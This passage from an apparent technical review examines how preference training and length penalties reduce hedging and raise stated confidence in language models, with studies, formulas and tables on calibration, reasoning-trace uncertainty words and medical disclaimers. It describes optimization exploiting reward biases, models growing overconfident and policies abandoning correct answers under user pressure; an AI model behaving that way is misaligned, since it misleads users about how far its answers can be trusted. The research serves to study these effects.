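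Reward gaps also vary from prompt to prompt, so an average gap can be misleading. Suppose a hedge lowers the reward by 1 on half the prompts and doesn't change it on the other half. The average reduction is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reduction of 0.5 on every prompt would lower the hedge rate from 30% to 0.3%. With the uneven gaps, hedges would almost vanish on one half and stay at 30% on the other, for an overall rate of 15%.

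Training a model to hedge less on easy questions would probably also affect its hedging on hard ones. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyzes how an update from one prompt changes the policy's output on others. Language models represent many contexts in similar ways, so one part of the update raises the probability of a rewarded token more than that of other tokens, whatever the context. A policy that learns to skip "I think" on easy questions may therefore skip it on hard ones too, though Tomihari measured token probabilities and did not study hedging.

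Hedges also come with other features that affect the reward. Lamparth and colleagues name length, politeness and hedging as features that may be correlated. Suppose a hedge by itself lowers the reward by 0.5, but hedged responses are also longer, and their length raises it by 0.4. The net gap in the policy's own samples is then only −0.1, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the hedge rate falls to 13.6%, rather than the 0.3% that a gap of −0.5 would produce. A controlled test that adds a hedge to an otherwise identical answer measures the 0.5 reduction, so in this case it overstates the pressure against hedging.

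Finally, reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces. As Goldberg notes, a model that never says "I don't know" can't receive a reward for saying it. The formula gives the same result, since a response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after optimization, whatever its reward.

Very rare hedges are nearly as hard to reinforce. Suppose the policy hedges one response in 1,000. With a reward gap of +0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal hedge rate would be about 13%, but only about one in 125 groups of eight samples would contain a hedge to learn from. Goldberg suggests starting with supervised examples of "I don't know", so that the policy already gives some such answers when reinforcement learning begins. A loss of hedges is also hard to reverse, because once training has removed nearly all of them, few are left for a better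 reward to reinforce.

### DPO and best-of-n selection

Direct preference optimization (DPO) produces the same pressure. Its loss comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy, so that the policy's own probabilities express the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

If the plain answer wins 55% of the pairs, the best fit is again a gap of 0.2, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the hedge rate again falls from 30% to 5.5%. But if the plain answer wins every pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the end of training limits the change. In DPO, direct evidence about hedging comes only from stored pairs in which one response hedges more than the other.

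In best-of-$n$ selection, the model generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. If hedging lowers the score and nothing else affects it, a hedged response is selected only when all $n$ responses are hedged. For a model that originally hedges 30% of the time, this happens 9% of the time with two responses and 0.8% with four. The size of the score difference doesn't matter, because a response that scores 0.01 higher is selected just as reliably as one that scores 5 higher.

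Other differences between responses weaken this effect. Suppose a hedge lowers a response's score by 0.5, while everything else about the response adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1. The higher-scoring of two responses is then hedged 24% of the time instead of 9%. The model stays the same if developers use selection only to choose which answer to show. If they fine-tune it to reproduce the selected responses and then repeat the process, the hedge rate in this example would fall from 30% to 24%, then 19%, then 15% after three rounds.

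## Measured changes in hedging and confidence after training

The most direct test would be to ask a model the same ordinary questions just before and just after preference optimization and count the hedges in its answers. The closest published studies differ from this design. Several ask the model to express its certainty, others compare models that differ in more than one training stage, and the most detailed counts come from reasoning traces, where words like "maybe" serve a different purpose than in answers.

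### Before and after preference optimization

Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: davinci, a base model; text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions. The base and fine-tuned models produced more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF models produced more boosters than hedges. Since the fine-tuned GPT model still produced more hedges, the change seems to have come with RLHF rather than with learning to answer questions.

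The LLaMA-2 comparison is weaker because the chat models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and either could have caused the change. The GPT comparison separates the two stages, but the models are commercial releases, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them. The switch also isn't universal, since the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model still used more hedges than boosters in the main experiment with nine models.

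The prompts are a bigger problem because 40 of the 49 asked the model to express its certainty. A base model may react to such a request quite differently from a chat model, so part of the change could come from better instruction-following. The request had a practical purpose, since if only 5% of answers to an ordinary prompt contain a hedge or a booster, 284 questions yield only about 14 such answers per model.

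A model can also go from using more hedges than boosters to using more boosters than hedges without hedging less often. For example, a base model might hedge 15% of its answers and boost 10%, while the trained model still hedges 15% but boosts 25%.

Leng and colleagues isolated the preference stage better, though they measured stated confidence, not wording. They compared published supervised fine-tuned models with their preference-trained versions, using Llama 3 8B for PPO and Tulu 2 7B for DPO. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. In both pairs, the ratings covered much of the scale before preference training and clustered near the top afterward.

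The two models in each pair differ in little besides preference training, so this is good evidence that preference training raised their stated confidence. The models probably didn't learn this from practice at rating themselves. In a further PPO experiment by Leng and colleagues, none of the 20,480 training prompts asked for a confidence score, yet the calibration of stated confidence still got worse. The policy apparently learned something from ordinary responses that also affected its confidence scores. A learned tendency toward confident wording could explain this, but Leng and colleagues didn't count hedges or boosters in the experiment.

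Preference training doesn't always have this effect. In the GRPO run by Lamparth and colleagues without a length penalty, average stated confidence was 0.81 before training and 0.80 after. However, the run was short and began from an instruction-tuned model.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), outputs rated as more assertive in tone also tended to be rated higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

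The comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from the rest of Llama 2's training, because the other models, such as Cohere's Command, were built on different base models. Lamparth and colleagues, who call the evidence uncontrolled, say the comparison models also had preference training, but on stored responses rather than new ones of their own. If so, the gap between the models reflects two kinds of preference training and can't show the effect of having any. Llama 2 also changed its style much more than the others when a prompt told it how assertive to be, so differences in tone may partly reflect how closely the models follow instructions.

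### Change within a training run

A comparison between two points in one run avoids most of these problems, because the base model and the training data stay the same. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, made such a comparison with Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. They trained it to argue about moral dilemmas from four classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged every pair in both orders, and its verdicts became the reward. Training went through the dilemmas twice, so the researchers could compare first-pass and second-pass answers to the same prompts.

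On the second pass, "must" and "should" became more common by about one standard deviation. Connectives that introduce a reason or a concession, like "because", "though" and "even if", became rarer. In an early answer, the reason given for a person's worth was "because it is a rational agent", while a later answer used "we must" to state what to do. But the hedge words "can", "may" and "might" also became more common.

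The rise in "must" is weak evidence of greater certainty. In moral advice, the word usually states an obligation, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva left "should" out of their word list for the same reason. Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words over the run. Adjusting for length shrinks the rise in "must" and "should" from 1.01 standard deviations to 0.26, so about three quarters of it is associated with longer answers.

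Within each group of eight answers, the researchers measured how the reward varied with each text feature. Among the features that shifted consistently, "must" and "should" were associated with the largest increases in reward. Features associated with more reward also tended to become more common, with a rank correlation of 0.61. This pattern, observed in a single run, matches the path from judge to reward to policy that the theory predicts.

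De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each setup only once, but two training variants produced almost the same rise in "must" and "should" (0.99 and 1.02 standard deviations). The first-pass answers come from a partly trained policy, so the comparison leaves out any changes at the start of training.

They also compared the untrained and trained models on 1,391 posts from people seeking everyday advice. When each model scored its own replies, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. When a larger, fixed model scored the same replies, the share fell by 10.6 points, a little over half as much. It is fairly certain that the share fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Training wasn't necessary for the change, since putting four example replies in the prompt cut the untrained model's share of indirect replies to 0.1%.

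On ambiguous dilemmas from another test, the trained model identified the ambiguity in 19.1% of cases, up from 16.0% before training. A model can evidently give more direct advice after training and still include acknowledgments of conflict in its answers.

Tomihari followed a different quantity through a run, the entropy of the model's output. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

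$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. In a GRPO run on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, entropy fell steadily from its starting level in the supervised fine-tuned model.

A drop in entropy is weak evidence of whether a model hedges more or less after training, because lower entropy means more predictable output, and hedging can be predictable. If a model begins half its answers with "I think" and half with "The", the entropy of that choice is 0.69 nats. If training makes it begin 95% of its answers with "I think", the entropy drops to 0.20 nats, even though the model now hedges almost every time.

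There are still few plots of hedging by training step. Open projects such as OLMo and Tülu publish the models from successive stages, so anyone could ask each model the same questions and count the hedged claims. The most detailed study of the OLMo checkpoints instead counted how often one word appeared in reasoning traces.

### Uncertainty markers in reasoning traces

In the studies of reasoning traces, most of the training rewards correct answers to mathematics problems and uses no preference labels. The results show how reinforcement learning can change a model's use of uncertainty words, but they are weak evidence about the effect of training on human or AI preferences.

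Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, compared GRPO with self-distillation. In self-distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, is given the solution to each problem, and another copy, the student, is not. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. GPT-5.4 counted the expressions of uncertainty in the model's responses. The average was 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation.

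The fall comes from what the teacher can see. Kim and colleagues gave 100 problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without the solution, and counted ten words, among them "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe":

| | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words per response | 182.5 | 8.8 |
| Tokens per response | 13,054 | 1,873 |
| Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens | 14.0 | 4.7 |

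When the model had the solution available, it used 95% fewer uncertainty words per response, partly because its traces were shorter. The density of those words (last row, calculated from the other two) fell by two thirds.

A student model that copies the style of traces written with the solution in view learns to write as though it had the solution, even on new problems where it doesn't. This is a version of Schulman's argument about imitation, in which the teacher knows more than the student. Kim and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning a model on 800 of its own correct traces. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on traces written with the solution in view, and to 51.0% after training on traces written without it.

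The effect of GRPO depended on the starting model:

| Starting model | After GRPO | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Somewhat more uncertainty words | Far fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode on | Fewer | Fewer still |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | Many more | Fewer |

Qwen3-8B used the most uncertainty words with its reasoning mode on and the fewest with it off. GRPO lowered the count with reasoning on and raised it with reasoning off, which is consistent with training moving each model toward an amount that helps it reach correct answers. Entropy didn't change in a consistent direction either. It rose in the GRPO runs on DeepSeek's model and on Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, but fell in Tomihari's run.

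These words appear to help the model reason. When Kim and colleagues reran GRPO with a penalty for each use of one of the ten words, even in a correct response, the traces became shorter and the scores lower. In a trace, "wait, is that right?" can lead to a check that changes the result, whereas removing a hedge from a finished answer leaves the answer the same. If the check settles the matter, the final answer needs no hedge, so more uncertainty words in the trace don't mean that the reader gets more warning.

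In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the published checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The checkpoints covered pretraining, mid-training (a later stage on selected data that includes reasoning traces) and two versions trained further. RL-Zero starts reinforcement learning directly from the base model, while Think goes through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning before reinforcement learning.

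| OLMo-3 checkpoint | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 4.0 |
| Base model | 4.9 |
| RL-Zero, step 1,900 | 17.0 |
| RL-Zero, final | 12.4 |
| Think, before reinforcement learning | 3.9 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 4.5 |

The word "wait" entered the model with the mid-training data. Reinforcement learning then multiplied its frequency on one training route and barely changed it on the other. Kou and colleagues also examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18. This fits Goldberg's point about models that never produce "I don't know".

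Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces full of the word, which brought its rate to 7.5 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't occur once in three million tokens, while accuracy nearly doubled. A control run with a higher length limit gave almost the same result, so pressure to keep responses short doesn't explain the disappearance.

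The size of the RL-Zero increase depends heavily on the sampling settings. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1.0. At 0.6, the final checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, six times the rate in the table. Kou and colleagues therefore compare rates only within a series that uses the same settings, which leaves the effect of the Think model's preference-tuning stage unmeasured. The rate was 4.8 at the end of supervised fine-tuning and 3.9 when reinforcement learning began, but these figures come from different series, so the difference may be unrelated to preference tuning.

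The model's use of "wait" also changed during RL-Zero. Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" followed within two sentences. The base model wrote it after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps, and the final checkpoint after 73.7% and 25.4%. "Wait" had become a better sign of an error, but it also appeared more often after correct steps. A monitor that treats every "wait" as the same amount of doubt would misread at least one of the two checkpoints.

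Automated labels also need checking. In a sample of 60 sentences, human experts found that genuine revisions of an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over RL-Zero training. One AI judge's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. The GPT-5.4 counts by Kim and colleagues could contain similar errors, but their word counts give the same ordering of GRPO and self-distillation.

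### Medical disclaimers in successive models

Comparisons between commercial models cover a longer period and say much less about causes. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, researchers put 500 common medical questions to 17 language models in early 2025, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the response stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The average rates by year of release were:

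| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

All the models answered the same questions, so changes in what users ask can't explain the fall. But the yearly averages are based on few models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2022, and 80.7% of its answers about mental health had a disclaimer, compared with 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a disclaimer rate of 57.2%. Without it, that year's average would be about 1.3%, so most models had nearly stopped using these disclaimers a year earlier than the averages suggest.

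The study also reports that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't match the rates it gives for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and to over a quarter of those about mammograms and skin photographs. The average across the four models from 2025 is about 10%, which is still a decline.

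The earlier study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and models remained very cautious when measured by how often they gave that advice. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 responses, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional. The definition made a large difference for Grok 3, which had no disclaimers in the earlier study but told the patient to see a professional in 89% of its responses here, in some cases urgently. The queries also differed, since Reis and colleagues selected patients with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom a referral is often good advice.

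Even with similar definitions, disclaimer rates vary widely with the question. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers. In the study of declining disclaimers, three 2024 versions of GPT-4o added one for between 0% and 11.7% of mammograms. GPT-4o may be more cautious about an X-ray of a disabled child than about a mammogram, or the difference may come from the wording of the prompts.

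Newer models haven't uniformly dropped disclaimers either. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included them in all of its text answers and none of its image answers, although each model got only five image questions. The study had no earlier models for comparison, so its results don't contradict the decline. They do show that the 0.97% rate applies to one set of questions under one strict definition, not to medical answers in general.

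RLHF is only one of many possible causes of the decline. Between 2022 and 2025, developers also changed the pretraining data, the size of the models, the example answers, the rewards and the rules about medical topics, mostly without publishing the details. A company could remove disclaimers by deleting them from its fine-tuning examples, without changing the preference stage. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the series of GPT-4o versions, whose disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in August and zero in November. A drop that fast suggests a change in later training more than a new base model, but we can't tell from it which part of that training OpenAI changed.

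The decline in disclaimers may also be due to improved accuracy. In the image tests, models that made better diagnoses included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Developers may have judged that better models needed fewer warnings. But newer models tend to be more accurate, so the correlation would appear even if accuracy hadn't influenced developers' decisions. The researchers say they can't attribute the decline to particular changes because developers don't publish how their safety features work.

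### The comparisons side by side

The studies that best isolate preference training come first.

| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Direction | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | Stated confidence, 0 to 10 | Same model before and after PPO or DPO | Up | Numbers given on request may not track wording |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Stated confidence | Same model before and after GRPO, no length penalty | No change | Short run from an instruction-tuned model |
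| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Modal verbs; indirect advice | First and second pass of one run; before and after training | "Must" and "may" both up; indirect advice down | Longer answers; the model judged itself |
| Tomihari | Entropy of the output | Successive points in one GRPO run | Down | Entropy doesn't measure hedging |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hedges and boosters, mostly on request | Base, fine-tuned and RLHF models | From mostly hedges to mostly boosters | Prompts asked for markers; LLaMA-2 chat merges two stages |
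| *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* | Rated assertiveness | Llama 2 Chat and other companies' models | Higher in Llama 2 | Different base models and training data |
| Kim and colleagues | Uncertainty expressions in traces | Before and after GRPO or self-distillation | Mixed with GRPO; down with self-distillation | Training used correct answers, not preferences |
| Kou and colleagues | "Wait" in traces | OLMo-3 checkpoints | Up in RL-Zero; nearly flat in Think | Rewards for correct answers; sampling settings |
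| *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* | Medical disclaimers | Models released from 2022 to 2025 | Down | Every part of training changed between models |

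## Length penalties that raise expressed confidence

Human and AI judges often prefer the longer of two responses, so preference optimization tends to make answers longer. Some developers counter this by subtracting a little reward for every token. In GRPO runs by Lamparth and colleagues, stated confidence stayed at its starting level without a length penalty, but with a strong penalty it rose and accuracy on trivia questions fell. They call this "reward bias substitution", meaning that a developer suppresses one unwanted preference in the reward and optimization exploits another instead.

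### Why a length penalty could remove hedges

A hedge like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" makes an answer longer. If every token costs reward, dropping the hedge pays even when the reward model is indifferent to it. Lamparth and colleagues used the penalty

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A hedge of nine tokens costs 0.36 with $\lambda$ at 4 and 0.72 with $\lambda$ at 8. The policy could also save tokens by cutting an example, but that might lower the reward model's score. Cutting a hedge would probably raise it, because reward models of the kind they used score hedged answers lower.

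Boosters use tokens too, so a length penalty favors plain statements over both hedged and boosted ones. It doesn't directly favor higher stated confidence, since "90%" is as short as "60%". Stated confidence could still rise indirectly if learning to answer without hedges also changes the percentage the model gives when asked for its confidence.

There is some evidence that models write more when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models questions with one- to three-word answers and told them to be as concise as possible. Responses longer than three tokens contained, on average, 12 percentage points less of the correct answer. Uncertainty rose with response length in the four models where they measured it.

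Lamparth and colleagues cite the study by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that unsure models hedge more, but Zhang and colleagues did not count hedges. They sorted the extra words into repeated questions, lists of several answers, ambiguity, added detail and formatting. Their example of ambiguity is answering a question about a dataset's size with "It is very large", which is vague but not hedged. *ClaimDiff-RL* also links length to hedging, by allowing one to three uncertain phrases in a caption of 150 to 300 words before its penalty begins. That allowance is a design choice, and the link has still not been measured directly.

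### The experiment

Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Meta's small instruction-tuned chat model. They trained it with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward model. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. During training, average response lengths diverged across the three settings, as intended.

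They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. The trivia prompt came from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, and asks for a guess and the probability that it is correct in a single reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each guess matched the reference answer. The table gives averages over the four seeds:

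| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

At $\lambda = 8$, every change except the one in MMLU accuracy was statistically significant. At $\lambda = 4$, the fall in length was significant, but the changes in confidence and trivia accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance with four seeds.

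The policy's average stated confidence exceeded its trivia accuracy by 24 points with no penalty and by 43 points with $\lambda$ at 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points. The other four came from a rise in stated confidence, which should have dropped as the policy made more errors. The fall in AUROC means that stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

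With $\lambda$ at 8, the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Sampling error on 1,000 questions would account for only about three points either way in a single run, so the penalty probably lowered accuracy much more with some seeds than with others.

The figures for $\lambda = 8$ are also slightly inconsistent, because ECE is 0.41 but can't be lower than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.43. The averages may cover slightly different sets of replies, for example if some replies had no readable probability. If the judge marked those replies wrong, a little of the fall in accuracy would be due to formatting.

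### The runs without a penalty

The four runs with $\lambda$ at 0 used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps as the runs with a length penalty, but their confidence, calibration and trivia accuracy barely changed. This suggests that optimizing against a reward model of this kind does not always make a policy overconfident, and that the changes in the other runs came from the penalty.

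Leng and colleagues did find that stated confidence rose after PPO and DPO, perhaps because their starting models had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Lamparth and colleagues began with a finished chat model whose stated confidence was already 25 points above its accuracy. Meta's training may have produced most of that overconfidence.

The runs were also short. The batch settings imply at most 2,400 prompts per run, compared with 20,480 in the PPO experiment by Leng and colleagues. Training still had some effect. When a user questioned a correct answer, the unpenalized policy switched to a wrong one 58% of the time, down from 65% before training. A longer run might have changed confidence as well. Training also cut responses off at 256 tokens, not far above their average length, so even the runs without a length penalty limited length somewhat.

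Stated confidence also differs from an assertive tone. A policy could become more assertive, as Llama 2 Chat did in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, while still answering "80%" when asked for a number. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count hedges or boosters in ordinary answers, so the unpenalized runs may have changed the wording without changing the number. An easy way to check would be to count hedges and boosters in the responses used to measure length.

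### Whether optimization shifted to confidence

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the results as a shift of optimization pressure from length to confidence. The trivia replies don't test the proposed mechanism directly, because they consist of a guess and a probability, with little room for hedges that the penalty could remove. The policy must have applied something it learned from shortening its answers to UltraFeedback prompts to a different kind of reply.

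The strong penalty also probably did more than correct a bias toward length. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, from 192 to 204. With $\lambda$ at 4, the length was 188, close to where it started, and the side effects were small. The large effects appeared with $\lambda$ at 8, when responses were 22 tokens shorter than before training, so the penalty had added a preference for brevity.

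A simpler explanation is that the strong penalty damaged the policy's ability to answer without lowering its stated confidence to match. Research on reasoning models makes this plausible. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers performance. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the strongest penalty made responses much shorter but limited the gains from training, because shortening dominated the optimization. The steady MMLU score doesn't rule out such damage, since a multiple-choice answer needs only one letter.

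More frequent abstention could also have lowered accuracy, because a judge that compares guesses with reference answers would mark "I don't know" as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure abstentions. They consider an increase unlikely, partly because their judge made this comparison, but the comparison wouldn't distinguish abstentions from wrong guesses.

However, damage alone doesn't explain the significant four-point rise in stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues propose checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to higher stated confidence when length is held constant. If it does, there was a reward for the shift. Another useful test would be a length penalty that doesn't count hedge words. If confidence still rose, the loss of hedges could not be the cause.

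Raising $\lambda$ did not significantly change how often the policies gave up correct answers under pressure, although a length penalty might be expected to encourage agreement because replies that agree can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies endorsing the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A correlation between length and another feature is therefore not enough to predict what a penalty will do.

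### Other ways of shortening answers

The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one training dataset, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. The nearest comparison is by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, who tested models with shortened reasoning traces. They asked questions that the accompanying text did not answer and recorded how often each model acknowledged this. L1, a method based on reinforcement learning, lowered this rate sharply in the smallest model and a little in the 7-billion-parameter one, but raised it slightly in Qwen3-8B:

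| Starting model | Original | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.0% | 34.6% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.2% | 56.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 79.0% | 76.2% |

Adding "Be concise" to the prompt changed the rate by at most 2.4 points in any of these models, so the large loss in the smallest one came from training, not from brevity itself. The policy that Lamparth and colleagues trained has 3 billion parameters, so a larger model might have withstood the penalty better. In *Phare* (2025), however, most models gave more false information when told to answer concisely. Language models, which tend to favor long answers, judged the responses in that study, but a manual check of 100 verdicts found three errors with the instruction and three without it.

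Shorter answers can also be more accurate. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with a reward for factual accuracy based on retrieved evidence. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the share of correct claims rose from 29% to 63%. This model shortened its answers by dropping doubtful claims, but a model trained with a length penalty can also save tokens by stating a doubtful claim without a hedge.

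Models can also keep their accuracy under a length reward if the reward is selective. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) rewarded brevity only in correct answers to problems that the model usually solved. Responses became much shorter with little loss of performance. This is partly because the researchers chose to report the shortest version whose validation score had fallen by no more than one point.

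With a different reward model, a length penalty may instead make responses more cautious. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained by PPO with a length penalty got worse late in training, as judged by GPT-4, and attributes this to patterns that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and harmlessness labels are known to favor evasive answers. But the paper gives only examples of the caution and doesn't compare how often cautious responses occurred with and without the penalty.

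### Why tests on fixed responses can miss the shift

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, checking whether its scores still depend on length and whether it still ranks the better responses first. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always show whether a bias was removed or just moved elsewhere, even if the test includes the true quality of every response.

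Their proof uses a simple reward, the sum of three features that we can call length, confidence and quality. Only quality truly matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. At the optimum, the correction changes the policy's average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

Here $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's responses, and $\rho_{LQ}$ is the correlation between length and quality. A reward for length also pulls up whatever accompanies length, and the correction ends that pull. The fixed test set doesn't contain the reference model's correlations, so the same reward model gets the same test scores in all four of these cases:

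| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Unchanged | Higher | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Lower | Higher | Net gain, but confidence moved |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Lower | Lower | Bias relocated |
| 0 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Lower | Overcorrected |

If confident answers are shorter because they lack hedges, $\rho_{LC}$ is negative, and the correction raises confidence.

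The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ selection and 0.61 for PPO. Such tests are therefore informative, but they can't guarantee that a correction works. An exception is when the test responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is known. Developers can then weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimized policy would do, although the estimate is poor if that policy favors responses that the reference model rarely produces.

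One published length correction estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length over all prompts, then subtracts that trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But optimization compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 responses, the correction made the picks slightly worse for two models and slightly better for two others.

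A second theorem states that developers can distinguish the four outcomes by comparing the policy trained with the correction to the one trained without it. They need to measure the average true quality of each policy's own responses, and the average of every other feature that might have shifted. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which distinguish the outcomes by changes in those averages. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

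In practice, it is hard to choose what to measure. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU in their experiment would have seen shorter responses and no loss of accuracy, and would have judged the penalty a success. They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases and found no evaluations that measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

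## When less hedging means worse calibration

A model that hedges less after training may have become overconfident, may have dropped hedges that were uninformative, or may have become accurate enough that the hedges are no longer warranted. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know how often the hedged and plain answers were right before and after training.

### The same loss of hedges with different results

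Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It hedges 40 answers, of which 10 are right, and states the other 60 plainly, of which 50 are right. Training then changes only the phrasing, so the model still gets 60 right but now hedges just five answers, one of them correct. Of the 95 plain answers, 59 are right. The accuracy of plain answers has fallen from 83% to 62%. The lost hedges had marked likely errors, so a reader who trusts plain answers now accepts 36 wrong ones instead of 10.

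A second model also gets 60 of 100 answers right and hedges 40, but its hedging is unrelated to correctness. It is right in 24 of the 40 hedged answers and 36 of the 60 plain ones, which is 60% in both groups. After training, it hedges five answers and gets three of them right, and its plain answers are still right 60% of the time. Readers lose no information from the drop in hedging, because the hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the plain ones.

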